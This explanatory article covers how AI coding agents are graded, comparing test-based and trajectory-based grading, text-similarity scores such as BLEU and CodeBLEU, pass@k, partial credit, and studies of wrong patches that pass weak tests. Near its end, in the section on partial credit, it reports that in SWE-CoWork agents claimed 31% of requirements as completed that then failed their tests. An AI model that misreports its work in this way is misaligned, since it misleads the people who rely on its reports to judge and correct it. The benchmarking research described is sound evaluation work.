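# Grading AI coding agents by their results or by how they worked

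## What can be graded when an AI writes code?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write computer programs. Researchers measure how well they do this by giving them a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks, and scoring each attempt. The grader, which turns an attempt into a score, can be a suite of automatic tests, a formula, a person, or another language model.

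Most graders use outcome-based grading, which scores only what the model delivers, usually by running tests on the code. Process-based grading scores how the model worked, such as which files it read, what it tried and what reasons it gave. Both names come from research on training models to solve mathematics problems. The choice affects more than public rankings, because companies also use these scores to decide which model to release and to train the next one. Both methods make mistakes, and their mistakes tend to differ.

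### Code generators and coding agents

The simplest system of this sort, a code generator, takes a description and returns a program in one go. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested one, OpenAI's Codex, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They gave it the first line of a Python function and a docstring, which is a short description of what the function should do. Codex then wrote the rest. In one problem, the function had to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Codex had no access to other files and could not test its code before returning it.

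Professional programmers mostly change programs that already exist. A project's files and their change history make up its repository. Many projects keep theirs on the website GitHub, where a change often starts from an issue. GitHub's glossary defines an issue as a suggested improvement, task or question about the repository. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, which is a proposal to change the code. The maintainers, who run the project, then merge the change into the code or reject it. A patch is the change itself, written as lines to add and delete.

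The tasks in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) come from 2,294 real issues in 12 Python projects. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The human fix that the project accepted, called the reference patch, counts as the correct solution. It changes only 33 lines on average, so much of the job is finding where those lines go.

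A coding agent finds the code that needs changing as well as writing the change. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) call a language model an agent when it repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback on them. At each step of their system, the model writes a short thought and a command, and the surrounding software runs the command and returns the output to the model. In one run, the software displayed part of a 3,093-line file. The model wrote that the code needed a check that all powers were the same, and in the same step it replaced lines 404 to 407. The software then displayed the updated file, and the model went on to its next step.

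An agent's score depends heavily on its harness, the software around the model. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the SWE-bench tasks when a search program picked out files and the model had to write the patch directly, but 12.47% when it worked inside SWE-agent. Scores have risen since then. By early 2026 leading models scored above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked by hand, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. But an agent's grade still measures the model and its harness together.

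An agent's run produces a trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls, tool outputs, and edits. It usually includes the chain of thought, the text in which the model explains its reasoning. A code generator that answers in a single response leaves much less to examine.

### A function with a bug

A very small case is enough to show how graders differ. Suppose a repository contains this function for the median, the middle value of a list of numbers:

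```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the numbers and returns the one in the middle. That works for lists of odd length. A list of even length has two middle values, and the median is their average, so `[1, 2, 3, 4]` should give 2.5. The function returns 3. Someone files an issue, and a maintainer writes the reference patch, patch A, which turns the function into this:

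```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    mid = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[mid]
    return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
```

The maintainer also adds a single unit test, a few lines of code that call the function with a known input and compare the output with the right answer. For the input `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, the function must return 2.5.

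Three agents each submit a patch. Patch B is identical to the reference except that its last line ends in `// 2`. In Python, `//` divides and rounds down, so `5 / 2` is 2.5 but `5 // 2` is 2, according to the exercise site Invent with Python. Patch C replaces the old body with a call to `statistics.median(numbers)` from Python's standard library. According to the Python documentation's *statistics* page, that function averages the two middle values when the length is even. Patch D follows the reference but doesn't sort the list before taking the middle values.

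| Patch | Result for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | Result for `[4, 1, 3, 2]` | Test | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sort, then average the two middle values | 2.5 | 2.5 | passes | yes |
| B: as A, with integer division | 2 | 2 | fails | no |
| C: call the library function | 2.5 | 2.5 | passes | yes |
| D: as A, without sorting | 2.5 | 2 | passes | no |

Patch D is a false positive, meaning a wrong solution that the grader accepts. It also introduces a new error, returning 1 for `[3, 1, 2]` where the old function correctly returned 2. A false negative is a right solution that the grader rejects. The single test produces none among these four patches, but a grader that required the same text as the reference would produce one by rejecting patch C.

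Both terms assume there is some way of knowing what is right. For a median, the mathematical definition settles nearly everything, but the issue doesn't specify what should happen with an empty list. Patch A stops with an indexing error, patch C raises the library's own `StatisticsError`, and the exercise on Invent with Python returns `None`. For real software, the standard is often a person's judgement. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "false negative" for a patch that fails the automatic tests although a maintainer would merge it. By that standard, even patch D could be acceptable in a project where every list is already sorted when it reaches the function.

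### Four things a grader can look at

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation as a mapping from evidence to a judgement. Whoever designs an evaluation has to decide what counts as evidence before deciding how to score it. For code, there are four candidates: how the code behaves when it runs, its text, its quality as a change to the project, and the steps the agent took to produce it, called the trajectory.

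Graders usually check the code's behaviour. On SWE-bench, the grader applies the agent's patch to the repository and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the problem is gone. The second group, a median of 51 tests per task, checks that older features still work. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the share of resolved tasks is called the resolve rate. In the example of the median function, a test in the second group, such as one checking that `[3, 1, 2]` still gives 2, would have caught patch D.

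A grader can also compare the code's text with the reference without running it. The grader may require an exact match or measure how similar the two texts are, as with BLEU, a formula from machine translation that counts the word sequences they share. The score depends only on the finished code, not on how the agent produced it. Text comparison was the main alternative to running the code. In 2021 Chen and colleagues wrote that code models were "predominantly benchmarked" this way, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that researchers often fall back on it where no unit tests exist. But in the median example, patch B differs from the reference by one character and is wrong, while patch C shares little with it beyond the first line and is right. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes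 that overlap of word sequences does not capture whether code works, and that differently written programs can do the same thing.

Code that works may still be a poor change to a project. A version of patch A that also renamed every variable in the file would pass the test, but a maintainer could reasonably send it back. The company Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around whether a maintainer would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* gives the criteria for a mergeable change as correctness, test quality, scope, style, and fit with the standards of the codebase. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists several grading methods, including tests hidden from the agent and a rubric, a written list of criteria, from the project's maintainers.

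Everything above concerns the work an agent hands in. Its trajectory, the record of the steps it took, is evidence of how it produced that work. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) sort each recorded step into one of nine types, including reading a file, searching, writing to a file and running a command. On one SWE-bench task they show, Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, reached a fix in 10 steps with no failed actions. OpenCode, running GLM-5, took 49 steps on the same task, with repeated failures and recoveries. Both patches passed, so the two runs count equally toward the resolve rate.

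The same record also includes the model's stated reasoning, which is a different kind of evidence. The harness logs which commands ran and what they returned, while the reasoning is the model's own account of why it ran them, which can be incomplete or wrong.

The choice of what to grade is separate from the choice of grader. Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. A language model can judge open-ended work, but its verdicts can vary between runs, and someone must check them against human verdicts. People set the standard but are slow and expensive. In Anthropic's made-up example, an agent must fix a flaw that lets users log in with an empty password. Tests check that the program now rejects such logins, and another check looks for the blocked attempt in the security log. A language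 model scores the code's quality against a rubric, and automatic analysis tools scan the code. A final check requires that the agent read the login code, edited a file and ran the tests. Anthropic says that in practice most teams need only the unit tests and a quality rubric.

### Grading the result or the method

The case for grading results is mostly practical. Once written, tests are easy to run on any number of attempts, and they leave the agent free to solve the problem in its own way. Xuan and colleagues, who want far more grading of trajectories, grant that judging final answers made models easy to compare and results easy to repeat. Anthropic's engineers found that checking for specific steps in a specific order was too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody foresaw, so it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". For example,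 a process grader that required the agent to sort the list would mark Patch C down for leaving the sorting to the library.

However, a result leaves out much of how the agent worked. Suppose two agents both submit patch A. One reproduced the bug, read the code that calls the function, and tried unsorted lists and lists of odd length. The other kept changing the last line until the test passed. Both get the same grade, but Xuan and colleagues argue that such runs do not demonstrate the same competence. It is reasonable to expect the second agent to submit something like patch D on another day, but that prediction needs evidence.

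Grading only the result also loses information about failed runs. The agent that wrote patch B found the right function and understood the bug but got one character wrong. It scored zero, as would an agent that never opened the file. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) observes both that a fragile or poorly grounded route can lead to a correct result and that a failed run can still show where the work went wrong.

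To use that information, a grader needs a standard of good work, which is harder to write down than the right answer to `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. Running the same test three times may be wasteful, or it may be a sensible check after each of three edits. In *ProcBench*, He, Jia and colleagues (2026) catalogue 11 kinds of defect in agents' trajectories, and they had to add exemptions for such cases. They also had two people review every trajectory independently and a third settle disagreements. Shu and colleagues avoid most of this judgement by using fixed rules, but some of their rules borrow a standard from the reference patch. They label a step "off-anchor" if the agent reads or searches a file that the reference patch doesn't change. An agent working towards patch C might do this to see whether the project already uses the statistics library. Shu and colleagues therefore present their labels as describing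 what happened, not as judging whether the step was correct. Both teams offer their methods as a supplement to outcome grades.

Trajectories also help check the grader. When an agent fails a task, Anthropic's engineers read the record to see whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. For example, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, where, among other faults, the grader penalised the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

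## Why run the code instead of comparing its text?

The CORE-Bench grader rejected "96.12" because it compared the answer too literally with the expected one. For years researchers graded whole programs by a looser version of this method, measuring how closely a program's text resembled a reference solution. Similar text is a poor sign of correct behaviour, and several studies between 2020 and 2024 help to measure how poor. But comparing text takes a fraction of a second, needs only one correct solution per task and never runs unknown code. Running a program requires someone to write tests and set up a safe place to run them.

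### BLEU: counting shared sequences

The best-known similarity score is BLEU, from 2002. It splits each text into tokens, which for code are names, numbers and symbols, and compares their n-grams, or runs of n tokens. The n-gram precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. If the candidate repeats an n-gram more often than the reference does, the extra copies don't count as matches.

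Precision alone would favour very short answers, since a program consisting of the single word `return` would match perfectly. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty for candidates shorter than the reference. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, gives the formula, which normally covers runs of one to four tokens:

```
BLEU = BP × exp(w1·ln p1 + w2·ln p2 + w3·ln p3 + w4·ln p4)

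BP = 1              if c > r
BP = e^(1 − r/c)    if c ≤ r
```

Here `p1` is the precision for single tokens, `p2` for pairs, and so on. BP is the brevity penalty, which depends on the candidate's length `c` and the reference's length `r`. The weights `w` are usually 1/4 each, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four precisions. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

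The median patches are short enough to score by hand. Patch A, the reference, has 51 tokens if indentation and line breaks don't count. Patch B also has 51 and differs in one, the `//` in its last line. The reference has only one `//`, which is already matched with the one in patch B's line that finds the middle of the list. So 50 of patch B's 51 single tokens match, as do 48 of 50 pairs, 47 of 49 triples and 46 of 48 runs of four. The patches are equally long, so there is no length penalty, and the score is 0.96.

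Patch C has the same first line, followed only by `return statistics.median(numbers)`. Of its 13 tokens, 10 match the reference, but only 3 of its 10 four-token runs do. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 51/13), or about 0.05, which lowers the score to 0.03. For patch D, suppose the agent wrote `ordered = numbers` where the reference sorts the list. All 48 of its tokens occur in the reference, and it scores 0.89.

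| Patch | Matching single tokens | Brevity penalty | BLEU | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: integer division | 50 of 51 | 1.00 | 0.96 | no |
| D: no sorting | 48 of 48 | 0.94 | 0.89 | no |
| C: library function | 10 of 13 | 0.05 | 0.03 | yes |

Any pass mark low enough to accept patch C would also accept both wrong patches. Without the brevity penalty, patch C would still score only 0.51, so the penalty isn't the main cause of its low score.

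The same thing happens with less contrived code. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reference Java function that searches a list and returns the position of an item. One candidate wrongly returns only whether the item is in the list. Another returns the position but writes the loop in a different style. The first gets the higher BLEU score because it keeps the reference's loop.

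A grader that required identical text would reject patches B and D, but it would also reject nearly every correct program. Naik tested ten models on HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex. GPT-4's programs passed the tests on 66.5% of the problems but matched the reference solution exactly on only 5.5%, so an exact-match grader would have rejected more than nine in ten of the programs that passed.

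### CodeBLEU: adding structure

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to repair BLEU by adding information about how programs work. Their score is a weighted sum of four parts:

```
CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weight + γ·Match_ast + δ·Match_df
```

The first part is ordinary BLEU. The second, `BLEU_weight`, compares only single tokens and gives the programming language's keywords, such as `return`, five times the weight of other tokens.

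`Match_ast` compares the programs' syntax trees, which record how the pieces of a program nest. In the last line of patch A, for example, a division contains an addition, which contains two list lookups. The grader removes the tree's leaves, which hold the names, and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also appear in the candidate. `Match_df` does the same for data flow, the links between each variable and the variables it gets its value from. It ignores the variables' names and positions, so renaming a variable doesn't lower this part of the score.

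The standard version gives each part a weight of 0.25. Ren and colleagues tried seven combinations of weights and recommended 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which puts most of the weight on structure.

In one of the CodeBLEU paper's worked examples, the candidate is a short Java function with the wrong return type, a missing brace and a variable used before it is declared. It scores 75.43 out of 100 on plain BLEU and 74.91 on the keyword-weighted version. It contains 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees (61.90) and 2 of the reference's 3 data-flow links (66.67). CodeBLEU is the average of these four scores, 69.73, so it penalizes the errors more than BLEU does. In another example, the candidate returns the wrong variable. Its BLEU score is 95.47 and its tree matches the reference perfectly, but its data flow differs.

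Patch B still scores highly on CodeBLEU even though it has the wrong operator. Its variables are all in the right places, and once the leaves are removed, its tree matches the reference's. Its data flow matches too, so it gets full marks on both structural parts. With equal weights, its CodeBLEU score is about 0.99, higher than its BLEU score. The recommended weights bring it even closer to 1.

### How well the scores agree with people and with tests

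A similarity score could be wrong about individual programs and still be useful for ranking models, if the errors average out. Ren and colleagues tested this on three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java functions. Each task had three or four systems, with human programmers counted as one of the systems for translation. Ten people familiar with the languages rated a sample of the outputs from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each system's average rating with its average similarity score.

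The correlations with the ratings were very high (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none). Depending on the task, they were between 0.923 and 0.967 for BLEU and between 0.970 and 0.979 for CodeBLEU. But each correlation was based on only three or four systems, ranging from weak to strong, and almost any sensible score will correlate with the ratings in a group that small and varied. On bug fixing, exact match had the highest correlation, at 0.999. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a small bug usually has one obvious fix.

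In bug fixing, the three systems had BLEU scores between 90 and 93 out of 100, but the raters gave them between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5. A function with a small bug has almost the same text as the corrected function, so even a system that fixes nothing can get a high BLEU score.

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) examined how big the gap between two models' scores must be before developers would agree that one is better. At the time, papers were claiming progress based on very small gaps. The study covered six similarity scores and two datasets. The first dataset, CoNaLa, consists of questions from the website Stack Overflow with answers that are mostly one line of Python. Twelve developers graded five models' output on it from 0 to 4. The second consists of program classes that describe cards in the game Hearthstone, and four people graded two models' output on it.

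Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and Sokolov made synthetic models by replacing some of a model's answers with ones that people had rated higher or lower. On CoNaLa, none of the six scores matched the human verdict with more than 95% certainty when two models scored less than five points apart out of 100. On the Hearthstone classes, which all have much the same structure, a gap of two points was enough. ChrF and ROUGE-L did best, though neither was designed for code. ChrF compares runs of characters, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence the two texts have in common.

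CodeBERTScore, by Zhou and colleagues, doesn't require tokens to be identical. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's role in its context. The grader then calculates the similarity between every token in the candidate and every token in the reference, and keeps the best match for each. Averaging these best matches over the candidate's tokens gives a precision P, averaging them over the reference's tokens gives a recall R, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). The expressions `math.sqrt(x)` and `x ** 0.5` both calculate a square root but share only the token `x`, and this method still gives credit for their resemblance.

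They compared the score with the developers' grades for CoNaLa and with whether Codex's programs passed the HumanEval tests in four programming languages. Both comparisons use individual programs, which is a much harder test of the score than comparing system averages.

| Comparison | Coefficient | BLEU | CodeBLEU | CodeBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues: ratings of systems, Java from descriptions | Pearson | 0.967 | 0.977 | – |
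| Zhou and colleagues: ratings of single Python answers | Pearson | 0.604 | 0.539 | 0.674 |
| Zhou and colleagues: passing tests, Python | Kendall | 0.393 | 0.366 | 0.422 |
| Zhou and colleagues: passing tests, C++ | Kendall | 0.112 | 0.175 | 0.327 |

CodeBLEU's advantage over BLEU disappears in the two Python comparisons. CodeBERTScore does better than both but still doesn't do well. The Kendall coefficient compares pairs of answers to the same problem. By the formula Zhou and colleagues give, 0.422 means the score put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. BLEU ordered about 56% of pairs correctly in C++.

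Naik found a weaker correlation, 0.16, between the vector-based scores and passing the tests, using ten models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of Python problems. Some of the difference from the earlier result may come from the method, since the two studies used different coefficients and different models. But that doesn't easily explain some of Naik's averages. On HumanEval, CodeLLaMA-13B had a higher CodeBERTScore than StarChat2-15B (0.705 versus 0.500), even though it solved only 1.8% of the problems and StarChat2-15B solved 36.6%.

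Chen and colleagues had seen the same problem with BLEU in 2021. They plotted the scores of Codex's correct and incorrect programs for four randomly chosen problems, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. They concluded that a model could improve its BLEU score without writing more working programs.

Similarity scores are still useful as a fallback where no tests exist, or where the code is an unfinished fragment that can't run. Some training methods also reward a model for similarity to a reference patch. Naik found a strong correlation, 0.72, between the vector-based scores and editing effort, meaning how much of the program a person would have to change. But Naik measured that effort by counting the character edits between the program and the same reference the scores use, which makes the correlation less surprising. Counting edits at least makes sense for patch B, where the fix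 is to delete one character, but the count would be high for patch C, which needs no changes.

### HumanEval and pass@k

Running the code avoids the problem that there are many ways to write a correct program, because patches A and C return the same numbers. Chen and colleagues also argued that programmers judge code this way. A project usually accepts new code only after it passes the project's tests, and some teams write the tests before the program.

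HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which might have included solutions to existing exercises. To protect their computers, they ran each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it from changing the host machine or reaching the network.

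A model can give a different answer each time, so one attempt per problem is a noisy measure. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any passes, but that estimate can vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c programs that passed, and calculated the chance from those:

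```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

`C(n, k)` is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs are among the n − c failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success. The benchmark score is the average of this chance over all problems.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, which gives 0.832, is biased. It treats the draws as if each program went back into the pool, so the same failure could be drawn twice.

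The score depends heavily on k, the number of attempts per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. The higher score is achievable only with a reliable way to pick out the right program, and the benchmark uses its tests for that. A programmer who wants a new function usually has no tests for it yet. Chen and colleagues tried a substitute on Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct functions, by picking the program whose tokens were most probable on average according to the model. This solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% with a single attempt and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick from 100 attempts.

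Companies still use pass@k for agents, with a much smaller k because each attempt costs more. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks from the company's own code, with three attempts at each. When n and k are both 3, the formula gives each task 1 if any attempt passed and 0 otherwise, so pass@3 is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once. Snowflake's best agent solved 62 of the 65.

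### How a merged change becomes a task

A project's history contains many ready-made problems for a repository benchmark. When a maintainer merges a fix that comes with new tests, the history contains the code before and after the change, along with tests that distinguish the two. SWE-bench and Snowflake's tasks were both made this way. The agent gets the old code and a description of the task. The human fix and its tests stay hidden until the agent has finished.

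*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to longer tasks. Epoch AI estimates that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in under an hour, while those in SWE-bench Pro may take hours or days. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. Eleven of the repositories are public, 12 are held back, and 18 belong to start-ups that gave access to their private code. When the benchmark came out in September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3%.

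Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page describes how engineers create the tasks. They first build an environment in which the project and its tests run, which can be difficult for an old version of a large program. Then they look through the project's commits, the saved steps in its history, for pairs of consecutive versions where the second fixes a bug or adds a feature. They keep a pair only if it has both kinds of tests that SWE-bench uses: fail-to-pass tests for the requested change and pass-to-pass tests for existing features.

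For the median function, the maintainer's test on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` is a fail-to-pass test, and a test on `[3, 1, 2]` would be a pass-to-pass test. The labels come from running the tests before and after the human change, so nobody has to decide by hand what each test is for. A test that fails on both versions gets neither label.

The task description needs more care than the tests. A hidden test may call a new function by the name the maintainer chose, so an agent that chose another name would fail no matter how good its code was. On SWE-bench, the agent gets the text of the original issue. For SWE-bench Pro, people write a problem statement and a list of requirements, and where necessary they specify the interface (the names and inputs the tests expect). They also check that the tests are relevant and don't fail at random.

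SWE-bench Pro also keeps SWE-bench's rule for scoring an attempt: a single failure in either group means that the task is not resolved.

### All or nothing, or partial credit?

This rule is harsh, since an agent that passes 50 tests and fails one gets no credit. But giving credit for the share of tests that pass would reward an agent that did nothing, because most of the tests pass before it starts.

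*WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, lists 2,532 fail-to-pass tests and 18,051 pass-to-pass tests for one group of 89 tasks. An agent that did nothing would pass all the pass-to-pass tests, which are about 88% of the total. Even agents that do badly tend to leave existing features intact. In the benchmark's main comparison, the agent running Gemini passed 97% of the pass-to-pass tests but only 9% of the fail-to-pass tests. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), in which agents have to discover bugs by using the software, found a similar pattern among 15 agents. Each passed at least 97.5% of the tests for existing behaviour, but the best agent solved only 59% of the tasks.

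Benchmarks that give partial credit therefore report fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests separately. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), for example, reports the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that the patch makes pass, the fraction of pass-to-pass tests that still pass, and a score that is 1 only if every hidden test passes. The fail-to-pass fraction is the informative one for measuring progress because it distinguishes an agent that built most of a feature from one that built none of it.

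*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, November 2026) shows how much the fraction of fail-to-pass tests a model passes can differ from its resolve rate. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories. The agent starts with a short briefing in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what it needs. It has to question them, search the company's records, settle contradictions and then write code that passes hidden tests. The top two of the eleven models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

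According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), the reference solutions for these jobs add almost 3,000 lines of code on average, spread over 60 files. With that much to get right, a low completion rate isn't surprising in itself. If an assignment had six independent parts, and an agent got each part right 63% of the time, it would complete 0.63^6, or about 6%, of its assignments.

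But another of the paper's experiments doesn't fit this simple picture. Xuan gave two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start, so they didn't have to ask anyone for them. The share of fail-to-pass tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra reached almost 79%, according to KIberblick. If each assignment had six independent parts, that should have raised its completion rate to about 24%, but it completed 8 of 101 assignments, the same number as before.

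Better information raised the fail-to-pass share but not the completion rate, so the extra passes must have been mostly in assignments that still had something else wrong with them. This is probably because most assignments contain at least one requirement that the agent can't implement even when it knows about it. KIberblick's figures for Claude Opus 5.5 support this explanation. Of the failed tests that researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though the agent knew the requirement.

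The completion rate is the relevant number for a company that wants to hand over an assignment and merge the result, but it is nearly useless for comparing models on very hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7, while none of the other nine models completed more than one. The fail-to-pass share still separates some of those nine. It also puts Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, at 63.8% to 62.9%, though the gap between the two is too small to mean much on either measure.

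But partial credit is hard to interpret as a share of the work. A maintainer might write twenty tests for one simple requirement and a single test for the hardest one. And if a Python test file imports a function that the agent forgot to write, every test in the file fails, including those for features that work. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gives agents jobs that other agents left unfinished. In 53.3% of the 165 such jobs it looked at on the DeepSWE benchmark, only one to three tests were still failing. *SWE-Residual* warns that these pass rates describe the state of the code, not how much of the work the previous agent had done.

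The score also depends on how test results are averaged. *WideSWE*'s test-level rates pool all the tests, so a repository with more tests counts for more. *SWE-bench Science* calculates a fraction for each task and averages the fractions. Suppose one task has 90 fail-to-pass tests and another has 10, and an agent passes all of the first group and none of the second. The pooled score is 90%, while the average per task is 50%. The resolve rate is also 50%, assuming nothing else broke, and splitting each test into five smaller ones wouldn't change it.

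The paper that introduced APPS, a set of 10,000 programming exercises, reported the share of tests passed as well as the share of problems solved, because so few solutions were fully correct that the share solved was too noisy. When Chen and colleagues used APPS in 2021, they left out the partial score. Both scores depend on the tests, which can be too weak or too strict, but either is a better guide than the agent's own account of its work. In SWE-CoWork, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed failed their tests.

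## How often do tests give the wrong verdict?

Patch D never sorts the list, but it passed because the maintainer's only test used a list that was already in order. A test suite checks a limited number of inputs, so almost any suite can pass some wrong programs. A suite can also fail a correct program by requiring a detail that wasn't in the task.

Measuring these errors requires a more reliable verdict than the original tests gave. Most studies take patches that have already passed, write extra tests and see which patches now fail. The expected answers usually come from the reference solution. A patch that behaves differently from the reference is suspect but not necessarily wrong, and studies vary in how carefully they check whether it is.

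### Eighty times as many tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did this for HumanEval with a method called EvalPlus. By their count, they raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. ChatGPT read each reference solution and proposed difficult inputs. A program then made many small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For each input, the grader compared the candidate's output with the reference's. Liu and colleagues also wrote down what each function could assume about its input, for example that a number is positive. They threw out inputs that broke those conditions so that a good program wouldn't fail on an input it was never meant to handle.

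One of ChatGPT's programs had much the same fault as patch D. It was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. The program sorted them but then turned the result into a set, which in Python doesn't keep its order. It still passed the original tests because its outputs for those inputs happened to be in the right order.

Across 26 models, the extra tests lowered pass@k by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. They also changed the ranking. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had done no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

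Which tests were used mattered more than how many. Liu and colleagues also made a smaller version that kept the tests that contributed most, an average of 16.1 per problem, and it was almost as good at catching wrong programs.

### Wrong patches that pass on SWE-bench

Extra tests are harder to write for a whole repository, where a patch can affect code in files that it doesn't touch. But the developers have already written some that SWE-bench doesn't use, because its grader runs only the test files that the human fix changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all of the developers' tests on three agents' passing patches from SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

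Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests that would give different results for the agent's patch and the reference patch. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged only 28.6% of them certainly wrong. The rest behaved differently from the reference without being clearly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' resolve rates by just over six percentage points.

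One of the wrong patches was meant to fix an issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off produced an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were 1 and 2. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. That removed the mistaken error, but with evaluation off the library would now also accept points with imaginary coordinates.

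In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to work out where in a project new tests belonged and to write them. When the reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results on these tests, two of the researchers reviewed the case. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test had values missing from both inputs. One agent's patch removed missing values from each input separately and stopped with an error if the remaining lengths differed, so it failed when only one input had missing values.

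UTBoost found 345 wrongly accepted patches, 176 of them on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. Correcting the results changed the rank of 40.9% of the entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24.4% on Verified. Weak tests caused some of the errors, and a fault in SWE-bench's grader caused others. The grader reads test results from a text log, and it misread some logs, for instance when a test's name and its result were on different lines. Fixing this fault alone exposed 79 of the wrongly accepted patches on Verified.

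UTBoost found insufficient tests in only 26 of Verified's 500 tasks. *SWE-ABS*, with the same lead researcher, searches for gaps more systematically and found far more of them. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthen the tests in two stages:

1. They look for relevant code that the tests never run. A program traces which lines affect the changed lines or depend on them, and a language model writes tests that run those lines.
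2. They look for code that the tests run without checking its result properly. A language model writes altered versions of the reference patch that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is really wrong or just another way of writing the same fix. If a wrong version also passes the tests from the first stage, a model writes a new test to catch it.

In a task from the web framework Django, the reference patch converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five agents' patches left out the conversion and passed, but they would fail if the password were stored as a number. The issue only asked for a different way of passing the password, so a reviewer could dispute whether leaving out the conversion makes the 25 patches wrong.

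The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 30 leading agents' 11,041 passing patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Of the 100 rejected patches the researchers analysed, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

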